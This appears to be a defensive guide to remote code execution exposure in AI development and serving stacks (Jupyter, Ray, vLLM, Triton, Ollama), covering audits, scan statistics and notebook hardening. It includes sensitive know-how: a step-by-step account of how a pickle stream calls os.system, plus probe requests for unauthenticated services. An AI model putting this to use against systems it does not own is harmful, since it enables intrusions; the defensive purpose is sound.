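# Remote code execution in AI development and serving stacks: how Jupyter, Ray and model servers are exposed, and how to secure them

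## How notebooks, task runners and model servers come to run a stranger's code

Remote code execution (RCE) means running a program of one's choice on someone else's machine over a network. It is the most serious kind of flaw in most software, but AI teams often use tools designed to allow it. For example, a researcher types code into a web browser, and a remote machine with expensive graphics processors (GPUs) runs it. Because much of an AI stack has to run code for remote callers, its security depends on who can call it.

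A team of four adapting a language model to their company's documents might run three services. They try out code in Jupyter, a notebook server. Ray, a task runner, spreads their training code over several machines. vLLM, a model server, loads the finished model and runs it to answer their colleagues' questions.

### What an ordinary request sets running

A notebook is a document that holds code, its results and notes side by side. Jupyter's server connects the browser, the notebook file on disk and the kernel, which is the process that runs the code (not the operating system's kernel). *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (Cao, 2024) traces what happens when someone runs a cell, a single block of code: the client sends the cell's text to the kernel, the kernel executes it, and the result comes back for display. Nothing checks what the code does. Jupyter's developers write in their security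 guide: "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution." Cao also counts the terminal and the file browser in Jupyter's attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can send input to a system. Someone who gets into a team's notebook server can usually read whatever the account running it can read, including datasets and saved cloud passwords.

Ray works on a larger scale. Ray's *Key Concepts* defines a cluster as one head node, which manages the rest, and any number of worker nodes, which run users' code. To start a job, a team member sends Ray a command such as "python my_script.py" and a description of the files and packages the script needs. These go in a web request to the address of Ray's dashboard, which in Ray's local example is port 8265 on the developer's own machine. The script can then send functions to worker processes across the cluster, so one accepted request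 may run code on many machines. If the job needs more capacity than the cluster has, Ray's autoscaler tries to add more workers, which the team would also pay for on a rented cluster.

An ordinary request to vLLM is less dangerous because the caller supplies only a prompt. The server runs the model on it and returns text, and the only code that runs is the server's own. But a model server also has to load models, and it may have a management interface for loading them or changing settings. In Triton, NVIDIA's model server, some backends (the components that run particular kinds of model) execute code from the model repository, the directory that Triton loads from. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, that code can use the files, credentials and network access of the process it runs in, and Triton provides no sandbox. Anyone who can put a model in the directory and get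 Triton to load it can therefore run a program. NVIDIA reduces this risk by leaving updates to a running server's repository off by default.

### Three routes to execution

The simplest route is a feature designed to run submitted code, such as a notebook cell or a Ray job. The attacker uses the service just as a colleague would. No patch closes this route because there is no mistake to correct, and people sometimes disagree about whether it is a flaw. For example, Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* (a CVE number is the public identifier of a known software flaw) describes a distributed computing component of PyTorch, a library many teams use to build and train models. The component runs code that arrives in a message. Several parties dispute the entry because they say PyTorch's developers intended this behavior. They may be right that it isn't a flaw, but a stranger who can reach the machine can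 still run code on it, and a scan for missing updates may not detect the problem.

Code can also arrive inside data. Data in some file and message formats can specify operations for the program reading it to carry out, so opening a model or receiving a message is enough to run a stranger's code. The most important of these formats in AI software is pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects.

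The remaining route is a programming error. The classic kind is a memory overwrite, in which a program sets aside space for some input, fails to check the input's size, and writes past the end into memory that may determine which instruction runs next. An attacker who controls what is written there can control what the program does. Many memory errors don't give an attacker that control. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* warns that XGBoost, a library for training decision-tree models, will crash on a doctored model or array because it reads memory outside the proper bounds, but this only causes an outage. An August 2025 item on The Hacker News' *PyTorch* page described a more serious set of flaws in Triton that, chained together, could give an unauthenticated caller (one who has shown no password, token or certificate) complete control of the server. Errors like these have a patch, and installing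 it removes the route.

### How reading a pickle runs code

Python's pickle module saves an object, such as a trained model, as a stream of bytes. Another program can later turn the bytes back into an object, which is called deserialization. The stream contains the object's data, the name of its class and the module where Python can find that class, but not the class's code. The reading program therefore imports the module, looks up the class by name and rebuilds the object.

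For some objects that is too simple, because rebuilding them takes a function call. Pickle therefore lets an object supply a function and a list of arguments, and the reader calls the function to get the object back. The trouble is that the default reader accepts any function it can import. The manual page for Python's *pickle* has a harmless demonstration, a stream of a few dozen bytes that someone wrote by hand. *Security of Python’s pickle and marshal modules* breaks down a near-identical stream into its instructions, and they run in this order:

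1. An instruction named GLOBAL names the function "system" in Python's "os" module. The reader imports the module and fetches the function, which passes text to the operating system's command line.
2. The next few instructions supply the text "echo hello world" and wrap it up as the function's argument.
3. REDUCE makes the reader call the function with that argument. The words "hello world" appear on the screen.
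4. STOP ends the stream, and the reader returns what the function returned. In the demonstration this is the number 0, where a program might have expected a model.

The call happens in step 3, while the program is still reading the file, so checking that the result is a proper model after loading it is too late. The stream doesn't need to contain malicious code of its own, because it can name functions that are already on the machine.

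Formats that hold only data avoid the problem. Python's developers point to JSON, because reading untrusted JSON does not in itself let anyone run code. For model weights, PyTorch's *Security Policy* recommends safetensors as the first choice, which is safer because it supports fewer features. The policy also states that "Pytorch models are programs", which is the right way to think about a model file from a stranger.

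A compromise is to keep pickle but restrict which functions the reader can fetch. PyTorch does this with its "weights_only=True" setting, which its developers call secure to their knowledge, though with a larger attack surface than safetensors. An advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, shows that loading a model with the setting on could still lead to remote code execution (OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*). A restricted reader blocks the easy attack, but the defender still depends on the restriction having no bugs.

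Pickle is also used outside model files. Ray uses a variant of it to move Python objects around, and some model servers send pickled messages between their own processes over ZeroMQ, a messaging library. vLLM loads the contents of its cache directories without verifying them, and some of the formats there can run code, so its *Security* guide tells operators to protect those directories as carefully as the installation itself.

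### What makes a port reachable

A remote attacker can use these routes only if they can reach the service. Whether they can depends on several settings, often controlled by different people.

A program accepts connections on a bind address and a port, the number that distinguishes one service on a machine from another. If the bind address is 127.0.0.1, only programs on the same machine can connect. *Security Considerations* for the OpenVINO toolkit recommends this address for its model server when only local access is needed. If the address is 0.0.0.0, the program accepts connections on every network interface the machine has, including any that lead to the office network or the internet. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, listens on 127.0.0.1 by default. However, *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) points out that Ollama's documented setup for several users changes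 the address to 0.0.0.0.

A firewall may still stop traffic before it reaches the machine. In a cloud, so may a security group, which is a set of rules about which traffic can reach a machine. On AWS, Amazon's cloud, only traffic that a rule allows gets in. A rule whose source is 0.0.0.0/0 allows traffic from every IPv4 address. This source setting controls who may send traffic, unlike the bind address 0.0.0.0, which controls where the program listens. A service with both this rule and this bind address is open to the internet if the machine has a public address and nothing else blocks the port.

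Containers, which package a program with its own files and network settings, complicate this. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 normally means the container itself, so a service there usually listens on 0.0.0.0, and its exposure depends on the port mapping. If someone starts the notebook container with "-p 8888:8888", Docker, the usual tool for running containers, publishes the port on all of the host's addresses. Using "-p 127.0.0.1:8888:8888" limits access to the host, although Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* notes that before version 28.0.0 other machines on the same local network segment could still reach the port. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that Docker diverts traffic for published ports before it reaches the rules of ufw, the firewall tool that ships with Ubuntu and Debian, so port 8888 can remain open even after an administrator blocks it in ufw. A cloud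 security group still applies because it sits outside the machine.

People can also reach a service with a closed port through a reverse proxy or a tunnel. A reverse proxy is a server that forwards outside requests to a program behind it. vLLM's developers recommend one because it can check passwords and forward only certain requests, but a proxy that forwards everything unchecked will expose a service bound to 127.0.0.1 to the internet. A tunnel carries traffic for a port inside another connection. With a tunnel over SSH, the standard tool for remote login, a team member can use the notebook server from home while its port stays closed to everyone else. Some tunnelling services give a local port a public web address. Their connections start from inside the network, so rules about incoming traffic do not stop them.

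Two flaws in vLLM show why an attacker needs both a route and a path. The first is in a component that moves a model's intermediate results between machines. The component deserialized what it received, so an attacker could take over the server by sending it a malicious message. The developers meant it to listen only on a private address chosen by the operator, but the underlying PyTorch code listened on all interfaces regardless, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*. An operator who had followed the instructions could therefore have an open path without knowing it. Outsiders could not reach the flaw if a firewall limited them to the port for prompts.

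In the other case, a caller could use vLLM's main interface without the API key that the operator had set, from version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 (OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026)). This gives a stranger free use of someone's GPUs, but the stranger would need something more to run a program on the machine. The flaw still scores 9.1 on CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 severity scale, so a high score alone does not mean code execution. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) page also shows that the flaw is not in the KEV catalog, in which the US agency CISA lists flaws known to have been exploited and sets repair deadlines for federal agencies. Its absence is only weak reassurance, since attackers may use a flaw before anyone reports it.

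### Authentication, authorization and encryption

Once a caller can reach a port, three separate protections may apply. Authentication establishes who is calling, usually with a password or a token (a secret string that the client sends with each request). Authorization determines what that caller may do. Encryption keeps others on the network from reading the traffic. People often call a service "secured" when it has only one of the three.

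Jupyter turns on token authentication by default but leaves authorization off, so any user who logs in can do everything. Turning authorization on takes some thought, because permission to use a kernel is in practice permission to do nearly anything else. For example, an intern who is barred from changing files through the file browser but allowed to run cells can still change the files with a line of Python.

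Encryption alone usually doesn't restrict who can connect, so a stranger can still send a job to an open server over an encrypted connection. Mutual TLS, a form of the web's standard encryption, does restrict access because the client must also present a certificate. NVIDIA offers it as an option for Triton. Authentication also needs encryption, because otherwise someone who can watch the traffic can copy the token and use it.

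Authentication can also cover only part of a model server. vLLM's API key protects only some of the paths on its web server. vLLM's optional second interface, which uses the gRPC protocol for calls between programs, has no authentication, authorization or encryption by default.

### The network the developers had in mind

These gaps are mostly deliberate. The developers of Ray and Triton assume a trusted network and leave the operator to secure it. NVIDIA describes Triton as one service in a larger system, behind a gateway that handles access. PyTorch's distributed features accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks. The stated reason is performance, which is also the reason XGBoost's developers give for not encrypting traffic between workers.

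This is a defensible choice within an isolated cluster, but every machine in the cluster must then be trustworthy, because an intruder on any one of them meets no further check. Operators must also isolate the cluster in the first place. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that when operators don't, exposure is "the predictable default outcome" and not simply carelessness. They cite a survey of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, built on 15 frameworks, which found that authentication and encryption were widely absent. The survey supports their point about exposure, but it doesn't count the machines on which a stranger could run code, since many of the services may offer only free model responses.

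The argument fits Ray better than Jupyter or Ollama. Jupyter requires a token by default, and an Ollama user has to change a setting before other machines can connect. Ray's developers make "platform providers" responsible for the isolated network, but a team of four may have no platform provider, only the person who started the cluster.

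## Finding out which services can be reached, and by whom

Anyone securing an AI stack needs to know which services are running, who can connect to each one, and whether it rejects callers without credentials. A small team can find this out in an afternoon, but it takes several checks because any single one can make an open service look closed.

### Listing what is listening

Finding reachable services starts with a list of machines. The cloud provider's console and bill show the rented ones, and someone has to walk around the office to find the rest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reminds readers to include rented servers set up only for a test. These are easy to forget, and strangers find them quickly. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 honeypots, decoy services that imitated misconfigured model servers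 to record what attackers do. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, roughly three quarters of which were only attempts to take inventory, for example by requesting a list of models.

On each machine, an administrator then lists the programs that are listening for connections. On Linux, "sudo ss -ltnp" prints every listening port with its bind address and the program that opened it. On a Mac, "sudo lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN" does the same. In IPv6, the newer address system, ::1 corresponds to 127.0.0.1 and :: to 0.0.0.0. An asterisk also means every interface. Any other address belongs to one interface, and the administrator has to find out which network that interface connects to.

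The list shows only the services running at that moment, so a check at night can miss a notebook server that a colleague starts every morning. Without "sudo", the list may omit the names of other people's programs. A service in a container may appear under Docker's name or not at all, so "docker ps" is a useful second check, as it prints the running containers and the ports they publish. A service on 127.0.0.1 may still be reachable from other machines through a reverse proxy or a tunnel.

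Other software can also undo a safe default such as Ollama's. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that the Windows setup of NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, exposed Ollama's unauthenticated API. The ports are worth listing again after installing anything that works with an existing service.

### Matching ports to services

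Most AI services use a default port unless someone chooses another. Besides the services already introduced, a team may find TorchServe, a model server for PyTorch models, or MLflow, which records training runs and the models they produce. Default ports can change between releases, so the manual for the installed version is the definitive reference.

| Service | Default port | What a caller finds there | Harmless request to try without a credential |
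|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter | 8888 | Notebooks, files, terminals | List the running kernels |
| Ray dashboard | 8265 | Cluster status, job submission | List the jobs |
| Ray client | 10001 | Python sessions on the cluster | See whether the port accepts a connection |
| Ray Serve | 8000 | Models deployed on Ray | List the routes |
| vLLM | 8000 | Prompts and answers | List the models |
| Triton | 8000 (HTTP), 8001 (gRPC), 8002 (metrics) | Predictions, model management | Ask for the server's metadata |
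| TorchServe | 8080 (predictions), 8081 (management), 8082 (metrics) | Predictions, model management | List the models on 8081 |
| Ollama | 11434 | Prompts, model downloads and deletion | List the models |
| MLflow | 5000 | Training records, stored models | List the experiments |

The program name in the first list is better evidence of what a service is than its port number. Port 8000 could be vLLM, Triton, Ray Serve or an unrelated web application. If port 8888 is taken, Jupyter uses the next free one, so a machine with three users may have notebook servers on 8888, 8889 and 8890.

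Some owners deliberately move a service off its default port. In *Ollama Drama* (2025), the internet-scanning company Censys reported that more than a quarter of the exposed Ollama servers it found were on a port other than the default, 11434, and some were only one port away, on 11435. Censys suspects that these owners were hoping to hide their servers. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* suggests changing default ports to make scanning harder. This may deter attackers who check only the default ports, but Censys still found the servers because it scans all 65,535 ports.

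### Testing from outside and from the next machine

The list of ports shows which connections a program will accept. Firewalls, security groups and Docker settings determine whether traffic reaches it, and the reliable way to find out is to try connecting. Cornelißen suggests testing from a phone's hotspot with any VPN switched off, and only on servers the tester is responsible for. A port scanner such as Nmap can try every port on the team's own public addresses.

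A service that answers a request is reachable, but a timeout is much weaker evidence that it isn't. The firewall may block requests from a phone network but allow them from a partner's office, or the service may have been briefly down. It may also be open at another port or domain name, or over IPv6. Administrators sometimes write firewall rules for IPv4 and forget that the machine also has an IPv6 address. Scans of IPv6 are patchy because there are too many addresses to try them all. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed one exposed Ollama server among devices at the edge of IPv6 networks, but warns against concluding that exposure across the wider IPv6 internet is negligible.

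A team can also search for its own addresses on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* recommends that owners do the same on LeakIX's similar service. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that a server isn't exposed. According to Cisco, Shodan lists only hosts it has already visited, and it may fail to recognize a server behind a proxy or on an unusual port.

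The second test starts from a neighboring machine, such as a colleague's laptop, another virtual machine in the same cloud network, or another container on the same host. It shows what an intruder who had taken over one of these could reach. That is often more than can be reached from outside, since the developers of Ray and Triton assume a trusted network. The office Wi-Fi, the VPN and the cloud network may have different access rules, so each needs its own test.

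### Asking without a credential

The last check is to send each reachable service a read-only request with no password or token and record the reply. A command-line tool or a private browser window is best, because an ordinary window may still hold a login cookie. A status code of 200 with the requested data means anyone who can reach the service can read that data without logging in. A 401 or 403 means the request was refused. A 404 means only that nothing exists at that path. Login pages often arrive with a 200, so the tester has to read the reply as well as the code.

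An Ollama server that returns an empty model list still has an open API, as Cornelißen points out. About 80% of the exposed servers that Cisco found had no model running, but a stranger could still have put one on them.

The choice of request matters even more, because a service may require credentials for some requests and not others. Jupyter gives its version number to callers without a token, so getting that number doesn't show whether strangers can run code. Requesting the list of kernels is a much better test. A test of vLLM can give false reassurance, because its API key protects only some paths, and a 401 on one of those doesn't show that the others are protected. A web interface may also require a login when the model server behind it doesn't. For example, Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, can require a password while Ollama's own port stays open, so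 both ports need a test.

Suppose the team of four runs these checks. Their notebook server listens on 127.0.0.1, and neither test reaches it. The Ray dashboard listens on 0.0.0.0. A request to it from the phone hotspot times out, but one from a colleague's laptop returns the full list of jobs. vLLM answers the outside request with a 401. Ray is the urgent problem, since anyone on the office network can probably submit a job. The team also still needs to check vLLM's other paths. For each service, they record the machine, program, port, bind address and owner, along with where each test came from, the reply and the date. They repeat the tests whenever someone changes the network or installs something new.

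Vulnerability scanners can automate some of this work. According to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026), the Nessus scanner has included a check for unauthenticated Ollama servers since March 2026 and rates the finding 10.0, the highest CVSS score. A scanner only finds services on the systems it is set to scan.

### What a survey of 320,102 services counted

Researchers who scan the whole internet face the same problems on a larger scale. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the survey of 320,102 services that Hammouchi and Lenzini cite. Hou's team used FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan, and wrote a fingerprint for each framework, which is a set of visible features that identifies a program, such as a default port together with a page title. The count dates from April 20, 2025.

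The team then collected 158 API endpoints (addresses that each perform one function) from the frameworks' documentation. They sent requests without credentials to a sample of the services for each framework, large enough to keep the margin of error within five percentage points. Four of the results bear directly on this kind of stack:

| Framework | Services found | Sampled | Answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
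| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 | 80.5% |
| Jupyter | 24,531 | 379 | 53 | 14.0% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 188 | 1 | 0.5% |

For Jupyter, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 379), or about 3.5 percentage points. The true share is therefore likely to be between 10.5% and 17.5%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,300 of the 24,531 services.

Hou and colleagues broke down the survey responses by function. The only Jupyter endpoint that responded was the one that gives the version number. None of the 13 session and kernel endpoints responded, and neither did any of the six file endpoints. All 53 servers could have had a working token, so the survey doesn't show that thousands of notebook servers let strangers run code.

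Finding no open servers in the sample doesn't mean there are none among the rest. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* sampled cases has some property, the true share is probably below 3/*n*. Here that limit is 3/379, or about 0.8%, so there could be up to about 190 open servers among the 24,531. This assumes that an open server would have replied to the team's requests, which were limited to read-only ones.

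The other 86% are puzzling too, because a working Jupyter server normally returns its version to anyone who requests it. The fingerprint for Jupyter was the program's name in the text of a web page, so some matches may have been pages that merely mention Jupyter. Others may have been behind a login proxy or gone offline.

The total counts services rather than machines. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 of the services under a single domain name, served by two IP addresses. They take this as a sign of automated hosting from templates.

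### Why counts of Ollama servers differ so much

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about a thousand to 300,000. The top figure is a May 2026 estimate by the security company Cyera, cited in NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026). It is hard to use without knowing what period it covers and whether it includes decoys. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, reported 175,108. At the lower end, Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reported about 5,200.

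| Who counted | When | How | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA search | 155,423 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan search by default port | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One day, all ports | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely honeypots |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Own scanner, no authentication | 12,269 |
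| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan search by product name | Over 25,000 |
| Marr | Undated | Host names in certificate records | About 5,200 |
| Cornelißen, citing Rapid7 | November 2026 | One-day scan | 7,675 |

The largest gap arises because the counts cover different lengths of time. SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. It recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. That is close to the 21,100 hosts that Censys saw in a single day, so the two figures may well describe the same population. Home internet connections often change address, so a long count can also include the same computer several times. A persistent core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity.

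Honeypots, which are decoy servers, account for another large difference. More than half of the hosts in the Censys snapshot were on one of Amazon's networks. Over 70% of those hosts ran 49 or more services each, while no host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, ran more than 26. Real servers rarely run so many unrelated services. Censys treated hosts with more than 45 services as probable honeypots and removed them, which cut the total in half.

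Decoys might also help explain the high count from Hou and colleagues, who found 88,257 of their services on Amazon's networks. Their 80% response rate implies that about 119,000 to 131,000 Ollama servers would have answered, several times what Censys saw five months later. Sampling error can't produce a gap that size. In addition, 75% of the sampled servers listed their models, while only 2% gave their version. Hou and colleagues attribute this to hardening, but it would be strange to hide the version and leave the models open. Decoys that answer only the most common requests could produce this pattern, and so could a fault in the probing.

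Where researchers look also affects what they find. Marr searched public records of website certificates for names that suggest AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". This leaves out servers that have only an IP address. Hou and colleagues found no valid domain name for more than 210,000 of the services they studied, so Marr may have missed many.

Studies also differ in what they mean by "exposed". For LeakIX it means an API without authentication. Other researchers tested whether the model would answer a prompt, and far fewer servers did: 14% of those that Censys tried after removing likely honeypots, 19% in Cisco's study and 31% in Marr's. The Cisco and Marr samples came from such different places that comparing them can't show an upward trend, although Marr sees one.

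A claim that the number of servers grew 22-fold has a similar weakness. insecurestack compared the 25,000 servers found in April 2026 with Cisco's earlier count of 1,139 and concluded that better indexing by Shodan could explain only part of the rise. But Censys counted 21,100 hosts in the same month that Cisco published its figure. Most of the apparent growth probably comes from how Shodan labels servers and from differences between the two searches, since Cisco searched by default port and insecurestack by product name.

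Together, the scans suggest that roughly ten thousand real Ollama servers are open on a given day, and that many more are open at some point in a year. Few of them necessarily let a stranger run a program. Of the 12,269 servers that LeakIX found, about 1,000 had a version affected by CVE-2024-37032, a flaw that leads to remote code execution and that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. But strangers do find the open servers. Cornelißen reports that in Rapid7's scan of November 10, 2026, 4,209 of the 7,675 model lists contained traces of outsiders.

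### Ray, and newer totals for AI software

The counts for Ray differ even more. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report both "more than 230,000" and "over 200,000" servers exposed to the internet, up from the few thousand they had seen earlier. Hou and colleagues found 365. The counts differ mostly because they measure different things. Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan's data on Ray dashboards, while Hou and colleagues looked for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to models, which many Ray clusters don't use.

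The larger figures are still hard to interpret. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that some of the servers are honeypots and that they confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised, but they don't say how large either group is. If half of the Ray total are honeypots, as Censys suspected for Ollama, 100,000 real servers would remain. The share of honeypots could also be higher.

More recent scans cover AI software as a whole. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers with exposed AI software in July 2026, 63% more than in October 2025. Because both counts come from Censys, they are better evidence of growth than a comparison between two companies' scans, although Censys may also have become able to recognize more kinds of software. More than 40% of the servers ran the automation platform n8n, according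 to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026), so the total is a poor guide to how many Jupyter or Ray servers are exposed.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. If that figure excludes login pages built into the applications, the share with some protection is higher. The missing gate matters most for services that run submitted code, such as Ray. Attackers have been using open Ray dashboards since late 2023.

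## Securing Jupyter and other notebook servers

Jupyter requires a token by default, so a stranger who finds an ordinary Jupyter server can't do much with it. Intruders mostly get in because someone changed a setting, an add-on doesn't check the token, or they stole a token. Securing a notebook server therefore mostly means keeping token authentication on and knowing where it fails.

### From the browser to the kernel and back

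Suppose someone on the team of four opens a notebook and runs a cell that prints the first rows of a dataset.

1. The browser fetches the notebook from the Jupyter server with an ordinary web request. A second request tells the server to start a kernel, which runs as a new process under the server's own user account.
2. The browser opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send a message at any time. The text of the cell travels over this connection.
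3. The server passes the text to the kernel over ZeroMQ.
4. The kernel runs the code and sends the rows back over ZeroMQ. The server relays them to the browser, which displays them under the cell.

The server checks the user's token or login cookie in steps 1 and 2. The ZeroMQ connection is protected separately by a secret key for each kernel, which ignores any message not signed with its key. The signature doesn't encrypt the message. Jupyter normally keeps the ZeroMQ ports on 127.0.0.1, but other users of the same machine can still connect to them and may be able to read a colleague's output. On a shared machine, setting "KernelManager.transport" to "ipc" replaces the ports with socket files, which file permissions can protect.

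The kernel has all the rights of the account that started the server, so access to the server is equivalent to shell (command-line) access to that machine.

Jupyter also provides a shell, as a terminal in a browser tab. Turning the terminal off removes very little risk while people can still run cells, because a cell can run the same commands.

Besides the terminal, users have a file interface that can read, create, change and delete files under the server's root directory. Only the file interface is confined to that directory, so code in a cell can still open files outside it. Someone who can write files but not run cells is also dangerous, because they could edit a script and wait for a colleague to run it.

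### The token Jupyter creates at start-up

When Jupyter starts, it generates a random token and prints it in the terminal as part of a link. The token in Jupyter's own example has 48 hexadecimal digits, which allows 2^192 possible values, too many for an attacker to guess, however fast they try.

A client can send the token in a request header, in the URL or through the login form. After the first login, the browser holds a cookie and no longer needs the token. Setting a password turns the token off, so the server's security then depends on how hard the password is to guess. Jupyter made the token the default in version 4.3 of the classic Notebook, so an older installation may have no protection unless its owner set a password.

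### Settings that undo the protection

Most of these settings remove an inconvenience, so they are common in tutorials and in configuration files that people copy from each other.

| Setting | Why people choose it | How it shows in an audit | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServerApp.token and ServerApp.password both empty | Nobody has to copy a token | A request for the list of kernels succeeds without a credential | Keep the token, or run "jupyter server password" |
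| ServerApp.ip set to 0.0.0.0 | Opening notebooks from another computer or from outside a container | The port list shows 0.0.0.0, :: or an asterisk | 127.0.0.1 and an SSH tunnel; for a container, publish the port on the host's 127.0.0.1 only |
| The option "--allow-root" | Jupyter refuses to start as root without it, and many containers run as root | "ps -eo user,args" shows root next to the Jupyter command | An ordinary account that cannot become root without a password |
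| ServerApp.allow_origin set to an asterisk | Embedding notebooks in another site, or silencing errors behind a proxy | The setting appears in a configuration file or the start command | The exact address of the one site that needs access |
| A link that contains the token | One click logs a colleague in | Searching logs and chat history for "token=" finds it | Type the token into the login form; restart the server after a leak |
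| A container image or tutorial command that empties the token | The example works the first time | "docker inspect" shows the start command and environment variables | Remove the option and let Jupyter generate a token |

The command "jupyter server list" prints the current user's running servers with their links. A link without a token may mean that the server is open, but a server with a password looks the same. Configuration files can also mislead, because command-line options override them and the name of the token setting has changed. Older guides use "NotebookApp.token", while recent versions accept "ServerApp.token" and "IdentityProvider.token". An auditor should search for all three names, read the arguments of the running process, and then send a request without a credential to check whether the server is open.

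A Jupyter token is useful even on a local network. A guide from Code Climate (2021) defends leaving the token empty, partly because Jupyter doesn't encrypt connections by default, so anyone who can intercept the traffic can get around a token or password. This is correct, but it is a reason to add encryption. Most people on an office network aren't intercepting traffic, and the token still stops them. The guide also argues that a server has little need for a token if it is on a local network or doesn't listen on a public interface. That argument depends on the network staying as it was when someone emptied the token. If a colleague later starts the same configuration in a container with "-p 8888:8888", the server is open to everyone who can reach the host.

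Jupyter's developers advise against disabling authentication unless another layer controls access. That exception is reasonable for a server behind a login proxy, provided nobody can reach the server except through the proxy.

Running a notebook server as root makes an intrusion worse, though it doesn't give intruders a way in. An intruder with root can read every user's files, not just those of one account, and can also hide programs and change how the machine starts. Containers reduce this added risk but don't remove it, particularly when someone has mounted the host's directories inside them.

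Cross-origin settings control which other websites may use the server through a visitor's browser. An asterisk allows all of them. Jupyter also accepts a pattern of permitted addresses, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2187* (2026), the server checked only that the beginning of an address matched the pattern. A pattern meant for trusted.example.com also matched trusted.example.com.evil.com, which an attacker could register. Version 2.18.0 of Jupyter Server, the package that recent Jupyter programs run on, fixes this.

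A token in a link can end up in the browser's history, a proxy's access log or the saved output of a container. Restarting the server invalidates a generated token, so an old log is often harmless, but a container that has not restarted still accepts the token in its first lines of output. A fixed token in the configuration remains valid after restarts. If someone passes it on the command line, other users of the machine may see it in the process list.

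### Giving several people access

Giving everyone the same token is the easiest way to share a notebook server, but the whole team then acts as one user. Anyone on the team can read the others' files, the logs don't show who ran what, and when someone leaves, everyone else needs a new token.

An SSH tunnel is the safest option for a small team. Jupyter listens on 127.0.0.1 of the remote machine, and each person runs a command such as "ssh -N -L 8888:127.0.0.1:8888 name@server" on their laptop, then opens the notebook at local port 8888. SSH encrypts the traffic and checks who is connecting, and the firewall needs to allow only SSH. People who tunnel to the same Jupyter server still share the account it runs under, so each person should run a server under their own login. They should also keep their tokens, because anyone with an account on the remote machine can connect to its 127.0.0.1 without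 a tunnel, and programs on a laptop can connect through that laptop's open tunnel.

An authenticating proxy, a reverse proxy that requires visitors to log in, suits people who don't use SSH. It has to check WebSocket connections, which carry the code, as well as ordinary requests. The most likely gap is a direct connection to Jupyter that bypasses the proxy. If Jupyter listens on 0.0.0.0 with an empty token because the proxy is expected to handle login, a colleague can connect to port 8888 without logging in. Jupyter should accept connections only from the proxy, which can supply the token in a request header so that users never see it. As with the tunnel, everyone who reaches the same server shares one account.

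JupyterHub supports multiple users by starting a separate notebook server for each person who logs in. An administrator can connect it to the organization's existing accounts, which avoids another set of passwords, and should turn on encryption between the hub and users' browsers. Running each server under its own operating-system account or in its own container isolates users from one another. If all the servers instead run under the same account, a user can read a colleague's files from a notebook cell despite their separate logins.

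OSV's *PYSEC-2026-68* (2026) describes a flaw in shared installations that let a person with a folder called "user1" read, change and delete files in the folders of user10 through user19, because those names also begin with "user1". Administrators who can't update can rename the folders so that no name begins with another.

Another flaw affected jupyter-server-proxy, an add-on that many hubs use to offer other programs, such as the RStudio editor, through Jupyter's web address. GCVE's *GHSA-w3vc-fx9p-wp4v* explains that the add-on didn't properly check logins on WebSocket connections. Anyone who could reach the Jupyter server could use the programs behind the add-on, and could often run code through RStudio or a remote desktop. Jupyter's own WebSocket connections still required a login, so testing only those would have missed the flaw.

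Tunnels and separate accounts are probably enough for the team of four. JupyterHub takes more work to run, but it becomes worthwhile when people join and leave often or when some of them shouldn't see each other's data.

### Flaws that get around a token

Even a server with good settings can leak its token or accept a credential that should have expired. OSV's *CVE-2022-29241* describes such a leak. Jupyter stores information about each running server, including its token, in files in a hidden directory under the user's home directory. The file names contain the server's process ID, a number the operating system assigns. If the server's root directory included the home directory, a caller could try numbers until one matched and then read the token through the file interface.

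Exploiting the flaw required a logged-in session, but a malicious script running in a user's browser could use that session for a few minutes to take the token and send it to someone else. That person could then connect from their own computer until the server restarted. Choosing a root directory that contains only the project also keeps other private files out of the file interface.

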